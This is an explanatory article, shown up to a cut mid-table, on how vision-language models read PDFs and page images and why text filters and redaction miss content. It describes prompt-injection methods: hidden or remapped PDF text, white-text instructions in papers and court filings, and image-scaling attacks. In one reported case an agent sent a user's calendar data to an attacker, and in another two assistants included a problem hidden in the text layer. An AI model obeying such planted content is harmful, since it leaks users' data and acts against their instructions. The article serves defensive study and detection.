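# Hidden information in figures, page layouts and images read by vision models: redaction, screening and moderation

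## How a vision model reads a page, and what a text filter misses

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and responds with text or actions. People use VLMs to extract figures from financial reports, find clauses in contracts and turn paper forms into database entries. Older document software extracted the text from a file and worked only on that text, as did any check for names, account numbers or forbidden words. Such a check, called a text-based filter, inspects only characters, whether a person typed them or software extracted them from a file or image. A VLM can read the page as an image, and much of what an image contains is never converted to characters before it reaches the model. Private information can therefore leave an organisation, and hostile content can enter it, without any filter inspecting them.

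In an invented example, a clinic bills a patient, Ana Reyes, with a one-page PDF. The clinic's logo at the top is a small picture that contains the clinic's name. Below it, a typed table lists her name, patient number and three treatments with dates and prices. A bar chart, pasted in as a picture, shows how many physiotherapy sessions she had each month, with no numbers printed on the bars. The lower corner has a photograph of a handwritten note about her test results. A typed line names the relative who pays the bill, and a clerk has drawn a black rectangle over that name.

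### From the file to a picture

A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that software can process these instructions in two ways. Rendering produces the picture a person sees by painting the font's shape for each character code at the specified coordinates. Text extraction starts from the same codes but ignores the shapes. It looks up which letter each code stands for in a mapping table inside the file or, if there is none, in the font's own encoding. The machine-readable characters stored in the PDF, called its text layer, may differ from what the page shows.

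Not every PDF has a text layer. The clinic's billing software produced the invoice directly, so its table consists of real characters. If the clinic had printed and scanned the page, the file would hold only an image, unless the scanner also ran optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into characters, and stored the result behind the image. Anyone can check for a text layer by trying to select and copy a word, but a successful copy doesn't show that the layer is accurate, because OCR text can contain errors.

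A VLM takes pixels as input, so the page must first be rasterised, which replaces its text and drawing commands with a grid of pixels. Typed tables, logos and handwriting are then all represented the same way, as coloured pixels.

The image must then fit within the model's size limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives the calculation for a page of the invoice's size. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Claude divides images into patches, square blocks 28 pixels wide, and this page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 of them. Models on Anthropic's standard tier accept at most 1,568, so the service shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels. This reduces eight-point print from about 14 pixels tall to about 12. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, newer Claude models accept 4,784 patches and would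 take the same scan at full size.

Settings matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI uses patches 32 pixels wide, and its GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 2,500 of them at the "high" detail setting. The invoice needs 1,632, so it is not shrunk. At "low", the page must fit into a 512-by-512-pixel square, which leaves eight-point print about five pixels tall, probably too small to read reliably. A sender who uploads a PDF instead of an image has even less control, because Anthropic's servers convert PDF pages to images at dimensions the sender cannot set.

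### From patches to visual tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) gives the textbook account of the next steps. The software writes out a patch's colour values as one row of numbers. A patch *P* pixels wide, with three colour values per pixel, gives 3*P*² numbers, or 768 for a patch 16 pixels wide. The model multiplies this row by a matrix learned in training and adds numbers that record the patch's position on the page. The patches then go through the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns image patches into numbers the language part can use. The encoder adjusts each patch's numbers using those of all the other patches, so two patches that each contain half of a digit can together represent the digit.

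Another small component, the projector, converts the encoder's output into the language model's format. It produces a list of visual tokens, each a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a piece of the image. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of reading illegible text, describes this sequence of encoder, projector and language model as standard.

The area of the page that each token covers varies widely. On the shrunken Claude version of the invoice, one token covers a square of paper about six millimetres wide, enough for one or two lines of ordinary print. Google's openly available Gemma 3 compresses images more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 visual tokens. If the whole invoice filled that square, each token would cover about 13 by 19 millimetres, or some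 four lines of print. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) compares vision encoders on one collection of document images and reports from 196 to 4,096 visual tokens per image, depending on the encoder. More tokens preserve finer detail but require more computation.

The language model receives the visual tokens together with the user's typed request, say "How much does this patient owe?". It then writes its answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Vo gives the rule as a product of probabilities:

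p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

Here v is the whole set of visual tokens and tᵢ is the *i*-th text token. Each new token depends on the text so far and on the entire image. The model does not need to convert the name "Ana Reyes" into a string of characters between processing the pixels and producing the answer. A program that searches for her name therefore has nothing to search at that stage, although specialised methods can recover some text from visual tokens.

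Some recent models have no separate encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling as examples, which feed the patches almost directly into the language model. In the encoder-free models that Chen and colleagues trained, the early layers took over the encoder's work. The change makes little difference to someone running a text-based filter, because both designs take in pixels and neither provides characters to inspect.

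### Three ways to read the invoice

Software can get a page's content by extracting the text layer, running OCR, or giving the page image to a VLM.

*AdaParse* (2025), a study of PDF-reading software, notes that extraction is fast, works in any language and takes everything in the text layer. It returns the table from the invoice, and also the relative's name, because a rectangle drawn over characters does not delete them. It returns nothing from the logo, the chart or the photograph. Even the table may come out damaged. *Extract Text from a PDF*, the manual for the common extraction library pypdf, explains that PDF tables are usually text placed at coordinates, in the worst case letter by letter, so the software has to infer where columns and even spaces belong.

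OCR works from the rendered page. It can read the clinic's name in the logo, the typed table, the labels on the chart's axes and perhaps the handwriting. It cannot read the name under the rectangle, because only black is visible there, and it does not measure the bars. It also makes mistakes that text extraction avoids. The pypdf manual gives the example of o, O, 0 and ö, which OCR must distinguish by shape, while an extractor copies the stored character codes.

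A VLM given the page image can use everything visible, including the layout. It can estimate from the bars that Ms Reyes had most of her sessions in March, connect the handwritten note with the treatment it refers to, and use the width of the black rectangle. These readings can be wrong. OpenAI lists small text, rotated text and graphs that rely on colour or line style among its models' weak points.

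| Part of the invoice | Text extraction | OCR | Page image to a VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed table | Yes, though columns may be jumbled | Yes, with occasional misread characters | Yes, if the print is large enough |
| Clinic name in the logo | No | Usually | Usually |
| Bar chart | No | Labels only | Labels and approximate values |
| Photographed note | No | Depends on the handwriting | Often, with its context |
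| Name under the rectangle | Yes, if the characters remain in the file | No | No, but the width of the gap and the words around it |

Image files can also contain hidden metadata, such as the location where a photograph was taken. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes this metadata to its models, but anyone who receives the file can still read it.

Working systems mix the three routes, and the rule for switching between them determines which content is read. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a program that first extracts a PDF's text layer and falls back on OCR if extraction fails or yields fewer than 50 characters a page. It sends separate image files to a VLM. The invoice's table has far more than 50 characters, so the program would skip OCR and miss the photographed note. If the note were uploaded as a separate image, the program would send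 it to the VLM.

The large commercial services give current models both the extracted text of a PDF and an image of each page, according to OpenAI's *File inputs*, Anthropic's *PDF support* and Google's *Document understanding*. Other file types are handled differently. OpenAI would extract only the text from a Word version of the invoice, leaving out the chart and the photograph. Its guide advises developers who need the charts to convert the file to PDF first, but then the model would also receive the photographed note.

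A single setting can have the same effect, so knowing which model an organisation uses is not enough to tell which parts of an invoice reach it. In the Converse interface of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, Claude receives only the text of a PDF unless the developer turns on citations, a feature that links answers to passages in the document. Anthropic says a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens in text-only mode and about 7,000 with page images, so the token count gives an operator a rough way to tell which mode is running. This check is less informative for Google's Gemini models, because Google does not charge for the extracted text.

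### Where the filter sits

When a system extracts text and sends nothing else, the filter checks the same characters the model receives. The photographed note escapes the filter, but it never reaches the model either. Failures in this setup come from damaged text. If the extractor puts a stray space inside "Reyes", a filter that looks for the exact name finds no match, while a language model will most likely still recognize the name. Similarly, a rule that looks for nine-digit patient numbers will miss one in which OCR software turned a zero into a letter O.

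When the model receives the page image as well as the extracted text, a text filter checks the extracted table but not the image. The handwritten test result, the pattern of sessions in the chart and any sentence someone has embedded in the photograph all reach the model unchecked. Deleting the patient number from the extracted text achieves little, because the number is still visible in the page image. A clinic that filters its own extracted copy but then uploads the original PDF is even less protected, because the service extracts the text and renders the pages again from the unfiltered file.

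Running OCR on the page image lets the filter check some of the text it would otherwise miss, including the logo and possibly the note. OCR cannot extract bar heights, faces or a photograph of an injury, which contain no characters. The OCR software and the model may also process the page at different sizes, so that one can read small print that the other cannot.

An operator can put another filter on the model's answer, which is text. This filter can catch the answer if it repeats "Ana Reyes", but an answer such as "the patient had most of her sessions in March and is waiting for a test result" contains no name or number to match. And if the clinic doesn't want an outside company to receive the note at all, checking the answer is too late.

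### Leaking out and getting in

The first of the two problems concerns personal data, which is information that identifies a person directly, by lookup or in combination with other facts. On the invoice, Ms Reyes's name identifies her directly, her patient number identifies her to anyone with access to the clinic's records, and the treatment dates and monthly pattern of sessions might together identify her to a colleague who knows when she was away from work. The remedy is redaction, removing information from a document so that nobody can recover it. The clerk's black rectangle does not redact her name as long as the name remains in the text layer.

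Leaks often involve no adversary. For example, an employee uploads the invoice to get help with a payment reminder and uploads the test result with it. An adversary, when there is one, is usually someone who receives the document or can question the model about it, and who wants to learn what the clinic meant to hide. They might ask a model to guess the payer's name from the width of the rectangle and the patient's surname.

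Two measures describe how well a detector of personal data works. Recall is the share of items needing redaction that the detector finds. Page-level leakage is the share of pages on which it misses at least one. If a detector finds nine of the ten items on every invoice page, its recall is 90 per cent, but its page-level leakage is 100 per cent.

Hostile content comes from an adversary, usually one outside the conversation. Suppose Ms Reyes's insurer uses a VLM to process incoming invoices, and somebody has altered the photograph to include a faint instruction to approve the claim. The insurer's employee asked only for a summary. This is visual prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in an image so that a model follows them against its user's wishes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

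Liu and Ming define a closely related attacker for PDFs. The attacker controls the file, such as an invoice from outside the company, but not the user's request, and cannot access the model's internal workings or the software that prepares the file. The attackers they study plant only false statements for the model to repeat, so a page can be hostile even if it contains no commands.

Unwanted content can come from users as well as third parties. A user may upload a picture that the operator's rules forbid, such as a photograph of a wound sent to a billing service that accepts only documents. Content moderation handles such cases by classifying inputs or outputs as allowed or disallowed under a policy. The classification is the same whether the user meant harm or picked the wrong file.

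The damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the model can do. If the insurer's model only writes summaries, the result is a wrong summary, which an employee may notice. An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as by sending mail, running code or clicking in a browser. An agent that handles claims could pay the invoice or send Ms Reyes's private records to an address given in the photograph.

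## Checking that people, filters and the model see the same thing

When the clinic's invoice arrives, the insurer's employee sees the rendered page, the filter checks the text layer, and the VLM may receive the text, a resized picture of the page, or both. If these versions differ, the filter can approve one while the model acts on another. An operator's first task is therefore to list the versions of a file in the system, find out which person or program uses each one, and compare them.

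### The versions of one file

For the invoice, the list might look like this:

| Version | Who or what uses it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | The programs that produce every other version | Everything below, visible or not |
| Text layer | Text extractors, search, copy-and-paste | The treatment table and the relative's name under the rectangle |
| Alternative text | Screen readers and some extractors | A description of the bar chart, perhaps with the monthly figures |
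| Metadata | Indexing software and anyone who opens the file's properties | The clerk's name, the date, the program that made the file |
| Rendered page | People and OCR software | The visible table, logo, chart, photograph and rectangle |
| Resized image | The VLM | The same page with less detail |

Authors attach alternative text to pictures to describe them for people who cannot see them. The PDF format also lets authors attach replacement text to ordinary characters, so that screen readers and copy-and-paste work properly. The format does not force the replacement to match the visible words. Liu and Ming gave a test file with mismatched replacement text to ten programs that can both render and extract text, and five of them returned the replacement. An operator who inspects a file with one program therefore can't assume that another will extract the same text.

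### A procedure for comparing them

Liu and Ming argue that a system should decide which differences between the page and the extracted text are legitimate and block the rest. An operator could put this into practice as follows:

1. Store the original file unchanged.
2. Extract the text layer, the alternative text and the metadata, using the same software as the live system.
3. Render every page at full size and run OCR on the result.
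4. Line up the OCR text with the extracted text, word by word and in reading order, and flag the differences.
5. Shrink the rendered page to a size that the model accepts without further resizing. Run OCR again and flag any words that appear only in the smaller image.
6. Send the model that smaller image, and keep an exact copy of it with the model's answer.

If something goes wrong, an investigator needs the stored copy, because the original PDF alone doesn't show what the model received. An operator who uploads the PDF itself can't complete the last step, because the service makes the image.

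Many differences are harmless, such as the clinic's name in the logo, which only OCR finds. Words that software can extract but nobody can see deserve the most attention, whether a failed redaction left them there, like the relative's name, or someone planted them as an instruction. If the two versions have different words in the same place, either the OCR software has misread the page or the text layer is wrong, and a person has to check which.

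The comparison also has to check the order of the text. Liu and Ming built a page that shows the letters ABC, but some extractors return CAB. A check that only counted characters would miss this. Liu and Ming also built pages with columns that a person reads across but some extractors read downwards. In the invoice's table, the same fault could attach a price to the wrong treatment.

OCR makes mistakes, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and an attacker can exploit that. In one of Liu and Ming's tests, the page shows the review code LARK-27, while the text layer adds three invisible characters, XQ9, to the end. The service behind the Kimi K2.6 model dropped most hidden paragraphs but let most of these short additions through. A sensible rule might allow small differences in ordinary prose but none in amounts, dates, names or account numbers.

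Rendering and OCR took Liu and Ming over 20 seconds per academic paper, so 10,000 papers would take more than 55 hours on the same computer. For a faster first pass, they wrote a scanner that checks a PDF's structure for features that can make its text differ from what the page shows, such as characters stored in the file but never drawn. The scanner averages under 0.3 seconds per paper, or less than an hour for 10,000.

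The scanner raised few false alarms about hidden text, reporting it in 0.48 per cent of 5,000 PDFs from the web and 0.11 per cent of 4,722 academic papers. Font warnings were more common, appearing in 6.81 per cent of the papers, because TeX, the typesetting software many scientists use, often leaves out the table that maps character codes to letters. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these warnings and found them all harmless. The scanner detects all 25 mismatches in their catalogue, but they wrote its rules for those 25, so this is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. It seems best suited to sorting large numbers of files, with the full comparison run on flagged files and any file that can trigger a payment.

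### When the text layer and the page disagree

Remapped fonts are especially hard to notice because the page looks normal and there is no hidden text for a filter to find. The file can draw one letter on the page while the font's mapping table gives the text extractor a different one. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) made such PDFs and tested them on six platforms in *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More*. Most of the systems that relied on text extraction returned the wrong text, while those that used OCR were robust.

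Luo and colleagues also found that a file's metadata is poor evidence of how it was made. The research archive arXiv uses metadata and font clues to try to detect whether a submitted PDF came from TeX. Luo and colleagues bypassed this check completely without changing how the pages looked.

Liu and Ming catalogue 25 mismatches, including font remapping. Three override the visible characters with other text, eleven add text that the page doesn't show, three change the reading order, and eight exploit missing or ambiguous font information. In March 2026 they tested seven commercial AI services with harmless false statements and ordinary requests, such as asking for a summary. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the mismatches. When they removed the mismatches and repeated the requests 1,260 times, no service produced the false content, so ordinary model error does not explain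 the result.

The model had surprisingly little influence. Three Claude models of very different ability were vulnerable to the same 15 mismatches. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which apparently prepares PDFs differently. Running a model locally did not help much, because two popular desktop applications, Ollama and LM Studio, passed the false content of 16 and 17 mismatches to the model. An operator therefore needs to repeat the comparison after changing provider, interface or software version, even if the model's name stays the same.

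A capable model can sometimes work out that the extracted text is wrong. *Noroboto*, a post by the legal-software company Tritium, describes documents whose fonts scramble all of the extracted text. Leading models that had tools and time to reason got around this by rendering the document and running OCR themselves. According to Tritium, scrambling a whole document gives the model enough of a signal to try another approach. If only one price in an invoice were extracted wrongly, the model would probably get no such signal.

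A small experiment shows that noticing the mismatch may not be enough. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, requests for the AI solver to identify itself and to deal with a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

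With the second version, both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly, giving 3 and 8. Claude noted in its answer sheet that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote in its answer sheet that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not as instructions, but still included the extra problem. Neither assistant visibly complied with the other hidden requests.

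Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the experiment gives no failure rate, and he did not control how either assistant processed the PDF. It does show a kind of influence that a filter for suspicious commands would be unlikely to catch, because an extra algebra problem looks like every other problem on the quiz. The only sign that something is wrong is that the problem doesn't appear on the page, and a comparison with the rendered page would have flagged it before either assistant started work.

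People have already used hidden text to try to influence real decisions. In 2025, it emerged that some researchers had hidden instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to write favourable reports. A reviewer reading the page would see nothing unusual, but one who gave the PDF to a chatbot could pass the instructions on without knowing it.

On 24 July 2026, a man suing a medical company without a lawyer made a similar attempt in a Connecticut court. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that his motion contained instructions, in white three-point type, for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it. The court did not use AI to process documents. Someone there noticed that the filing had more white space than the man's other documents, and a closer look revealed the text. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., wrote that a filing's integrity rests on the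 premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote".

According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the plaintiff then hid more white text in his reply to the court's order to explain himself, and again on the morning of the hearing. He said he had been auditing the court's AI systems. The judge revoked his right to file electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes the case as probably the first documented prompt injection against a US court.

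In a Brazilian case earlier the same year, the court's own AI flagged a hidden demand for superficial scrutiny, and the lawyers were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. The Connecticut court relied on an alert member of staff. A routine comparison of OCR and extracted text would have caught the white type in that filing, because an extractor returns that text and OCR on the rendered page does not.

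### When resizing changes the picture

Even if the text layer and the page agree, the picture can change when a program shrinks it to fit the model's size limit. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one original pixel for each new one and ignores the pixels around it. If it shrinks an image fourfold in each direction, it keeps one pixel from every four-by-four block, and the other fifteen have no effect on what the model sees.

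From a normal distance, alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, look like an even grey to a person. A program that keeps only every fourth column picks the same colour each time, so it produces solid black or solid white. This is called aliasing, which happens when samples are too far apart and produce a pattern that the original does not have. To avoid it, a program must sample at least twice within each repetition of the finest detail. These stripes repeat every two pixels, so the program would have to sample every column.

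Aliasing usually happens by accident, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed that an attacker can also cause it on purpose, with images whose content changes when software shrinks them. Their attack caused errors in cloud image services from Microsoft, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent. A year later, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why it works. They gave an upper limit for the share *r* of the original pixels that influence the result:

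r ≤ (σₕ σᵥ) / (βₕ βᵥ)

Here β is the factor by which the image shrinks, horizontally (h) and vertically (v), and σ is the width in pixels of the window the program uses to calculate each new pixel. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a window one pixel wide, so shrinking the image fourfold in each direction gives 1/16. A window two pixels wide gives 4/16, or a quarter. When the share is smaller, an attacker has to alter fewer pixels and a person notices less.

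The sender can reduce this share by supplying a larger image, which has to shrink more. The scanned invoice shrinks only slightly for Claude's standard tier, so nearest-neighbour scaling would use about 74 per cent of its pixels, leaving an attacker little room to hide anything. If the sender supplied the same page at 3,696 by 5,228 pixels, scaling would use only one pixel in sixteen.

Whether people notice a manipulated image also depends on the software that shrinks it. Quiring and colleagues made attack images for three common imaging libraries, OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, and showed some of them to 36 people. Participants missed most of the OpenCV and TensorFlow images when these were shrunk more than fivefold. They always spotted the manipulation in images made for Pillow's bilinear or bicubic method. With these methods, Pillow computes each output pixel from a wider window the more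 it shrinks the image, so an attacker has to alter many more pixels.

Another method, area scaling, gives every pixel in a block the same weight, so a few pixels can't easily control the outcome either. But traces of the altered pixels can remain, and in the experiments these sometimes confused the image classifier. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed a filter that replaces the influential pixels with values calculated from their neighbours before the program shrinks the image. Quiring, Müller and Rieck later found, in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), that software can reliably detect attacks that change the whole scaled image, even when the attacker adapts to the detector.

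These studies mostly concerned image classifiers, where the attacker wants the program to mislabel an image, such as calling a cat a dog. With a VLM, the shrunken image can contain a written instruction. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this on products in use, with images that looked harmless at full size but contained readable commands after shrinking. The attack worked on Gemini CLI (Google's command-line assistant), Vertex AI Studio (Google's tool for developers), Gemini's web interface and API, and Google Assistant on an Android phone. It also worked on Genspark, another AI product.

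In the most serious demonstration, the researchers connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets software act in other applications. The user uploaded an ordinary-looking image containing text that appeared when the image was shrunk. The model followed that text and used Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user had no chance to see the instruction. Vertex AI Studio does show a preview, but Trail of Bits found that it shows the full-size image, not the shrunken one the model receives.

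The theft depended on Zapier's default configuration, which marked the connection as trusted and so let Gemini CLI carry out every action without asking the user. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a news summary for investors, Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its default configuration, because users have to override safety settings for the attack to succeed. This is compatible with Trail of Bits' account, since the automatic approval came with Zapier's configuration and not with Gemini CLI's own. But Google's reason applies only to the theft. The displayed image also differed from the one the model received in Vertex AI Studio, for which Trail of Bits mentions no such setting.

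Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a system has to transform an image, it should show the user the version the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The company does not recommend looking for the safest scaling method, because attacks are not limited to the three it studied. It considers broader safeguards the strongest defence, such as asking the user to confirm before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

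A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, so it is weak protection for an insurer that processes thousands of invoices overnight. Running OCR on the resized image, as in the procedure above, provides much the same check without a person. Shrinking the page before upload also prevents the service from shrinking it again unseen, provided the operator stays within the model's limits and uses a resizing method that uses every pixel.

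### How likely a resizing attack is to succeed

Trail of Bits did not publish success rates. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) reports a success rate of 84.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash for a program that adjusts the image after each of the model's responses, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed attacks. The higher figure covers one model and an attacker who can try repeatedly. A stranger who emails a single invoice to an insurer has a much lower chance of success.

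Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested the more difficult case, in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target. They made 300 textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, with words concealed in the pattern. An attempt counted as a success if a model failed to report the words at 512 by 512 pixels but reported them after shrinking. Averaged over four commercial models, the results depended heavily on the final size:

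| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 5.60% |

Services normally give a model far larger images of document pages than these. Even OpenAI's "low" setting allows 512 by 512 pixels. The danger is therefore greatest in systems that work from thumbnails, for example to save computation when first sorting pictures. Models that read the words did not usually act on them. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, two AI agents took actions relevant to the attack in 4.00 and 3.67 per cent of cases, compared with 2.33 and 1.67 per cent for the baseline images.

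The experiment weakens the case for relying on a better scaling method. Area scaling protects against an attacker who alters a few influential pixels, but Zhao and colleagues hid their words in the coarse structure of the whole picture, which area scaling preserves. In a separate test on another model, the attack succeeded on 68 per cent of images with no defence and 67 per cent with area scaling. Blurring, compression and random masking made no real difference either.

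Comparing several sizes worked better. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, takes one view of an image at 512 pixels and nine smaller ones, and rejects the image if text missing from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. It reduced the attack success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent, and from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent against attackers who had adapted to it. It rejected none of the 110 clean images in the two tests, but that is too few to establish a false-alarm rate for a busy system. Zhao and colleagues also did not measure how much time the ten views add. One extra OCR pass at the final size is probably enough for full document pages, but a system that uses thumbnails has more reason to check several sizes.

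### Rendering every page

Luo and colleagues recommend rendering PDFs and reading them with computer vision wherever security matters. Characters that are in the text layer but not visible on the page then never reach the model. Liu and Ming found evidence of this benefit in the web version of Gemini 3, where none of their 25 mismatches succeeded in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 succeeded at 120 pages. The service had apparently switched to text extraction, perhaps to save money, without telling the user.

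An operator who wants this protection should therefore render the pages and upload only the images. If the operator uploads the PDF instead, the service usually sends the model the extracted text, including the false text, along with the page images.

Rendering uses more tokens and risks misread digits. A possible compromise is to send the page image with only the extracted text that matched the OCR result. For the invoice, the model would get the exact prices from the treatment table but not the relative's name under the rectangle.

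These checks don't catch instructions drawn in the pixels. If someone has written "approve this claim" across the photographed note, those words appear in the rendered page, the OCR text and the resized image. Because all three match, the comparison flags nothing and the instruction reaches the model.

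## Finding personal data in page images

Before the clinic sends the invoice outside, it has to find Ana Reyes's name, her patient number and the treatment dates in the page image. To hide the name, a program needs a box, meaning the coordinates of a rectangle, around every copy of it on the page. Some detectors run OCR and search the resulting text. Others give the page to a VLM and ask for the boxes directly.

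### Detectors that use OCR

An OCR-based detector works in three steps:

1. OCR software reads the page and records the characters and position of each word.
2. A text detector marks the passages that look like personal data. It may use fixed patterns (for email addresses, say), a model trained to label names and places, or a large language model that judges each passage in context.
3. The program matches each marked passage to the words it came from and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses them.

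Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding personal data, has a module that uses OCR to find such data in images. Microsoft's *Presidio Image Redactor* states that the module uses the free OCR program Tesseract by default, is still in beta and is not ready for production. The Presidio project page warns that the toolkit is not guaranteed to find all sensitive information and advises adding other protections.

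An error in the first step can make the second fail. *From Redaction to Restoration* (Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier OCR system for medical images that confused "Bg" with "B9" and had a success rate of 65 per cent. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) reports that partly covered and low-contrast text is also hard for software to read. A rubber stamp across a patient's name could therefore hide it from the software but leave it readable to a person. Handwriting causes similar problems.

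A different failure occurs when OCR reads the characters correctly but groups them wrongly. *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection* (Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues, 2025) shows an image on which the OCR program EasyOCR put "Physician" in one box and "Charlotte Lu" in another. As a result, the text detector could not determine whether the name belonged to a doctor or a patient. Tables routinely create this problem because the heading that explains a number may be several rows above it.

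Forms also give text detectors less context than prose does. Wilson (2023), in *Redacting sensitive text from DICOM medical images in Python*, notes that name-finding models do well on paragraphs but are less reliable on short fragments. The models also miss names unlike those in their training data, so they protect people from underrepresented groups less well.

Even when the first two steps succeed, the third can put the box in the wrong place or cover only part of the item. Google Cloud's *Image inspection and redaction* says the service may return several boxes for one finding, each covering all or part of it. A program that used only the first box could hide "Ana" and leave "Reyes" visible.

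### Detectors that use a VLM

A VLM-based detector receives the page image and a list of the types of personal data to find. For each item it finds, it returns the type, the text it read, the coordinates of a box around the item, and often a confidence score. It may use the layout to recognise a patient number even when an OCR program has separated the number from its column heading.

The weakness of using vision-language models (VLMs) to find personal data is in the bounding boxes. Most VLMs write box coordinates as ordinary output text, and nothing guarantees that the coordinates match the text's location in the image. A model can read "Ana Reyes" correctly but place the rectangle over the line below. It can also produce output that the redaction program cannot parse, which leaves the page with no boxes.

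Truong and colleagues avoided the box problem by splitting the task among three tools. They trained YOLOv11, a small object-detection model, to find lines of text, used EasyOCR to read each line, and asked GPT-4o which lines contained patient information. On 1,000 medical images with artificial text, this pipeline found 98.1 per cent of about 1,550 private items. GPT-4o alone returned no coordinates, and it missed and invented more text. Presidio found only 30.2 per cent, though it was roughly ten times as fast as one of the GPT-4o pipelines.

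In the same experiment, the best pipeline recognised 99.95 per cent of the images that contained private text, but an image counted as recognised even if the detector found only one item in it. This image-level recall is useful for deciding which images need attention, but it does not measure how many images were safe after redaction.

In a follow-up, *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines*, Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a VLM should also replace the OCR program. GPT-4o had a word error rate of 3 per cent, against 29 per cent for EasyOCR. But using GPT-4o to read the text raised recall only from 98.8 to 99.3 per cent on one set of images, and lowered it from 98.5 to 97.7 per cent on another. Better reading added little because GPT-4o could already work out most of EasyOCR's garbled words from context when it judged the text.

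VLMs also misread small print. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled with pieces of an image under 12 pixels. They could misread "20160730" as "28168730", which no longer looks like a date. On Anthropic's standard tier, the invoice's eight-point print is close to that limit.

### LeakageBench

Those medical tests used artificial text on scans. For ordinary business documents, the most direct evidence comes from *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026), a benchmark of 500 pages from 291 public documents, mostly invoices, emails, forms and letters. Two annotators each marked half the pages, drawing a total of 11,954 boxes by hand around the items to find. They checked each other's work on 50 pages and agreed almost completely.

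Their three main groups match the ways in which the invoice could identify Ms Reyes:

| Group | Examples | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | Names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses | 3,779 |
| Linkage keys | Customer, invoice, contract and case numbers | 536 |
| Contextual identifiers | Dates, places, organisation names | 7,400 |

The remaining 239 items are signatures and reference codes. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues call the direct identifiers and linkage keys critical, and these total 4,315, an average of 8.63 per page. Dates make up more than half of all the items, largely because one set of advertising invoices has about 26 dates per page, so the results for critical items are a better measure of serious leaks.

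A detector's box counts as a match if it overlaps the hand-drawn box closely enough. The measure is intersection over union:

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. A predicted box counts in the main results only if it scores at least 0.75. Each predicted box can match only one item, so a single rectangle over the whole page gets no credit. For the leak rate, the detector must also give the right type, so an invoice number labelled as a customer number counts as leaked even if the box is perfect.

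Vijaya Kumar and colleagues tested 14 configurations without training any of them on the benchmark. Nine used OCR and five gave the page image to a VLM. The table shows most of them. Localisation F1 combines precision (the share of boxes that are right) and recall into a score from 0 to 1, ignoring the type of personal data. The last two columns give the share of pages with critical identifiers that leaked at least one.

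| System | Localisation F1 | Pages leaking, IoU 0.75 | Pages leaking, IoU 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OCR-based** | | | |
| Presidio with Tesseract | 0.137 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.164 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
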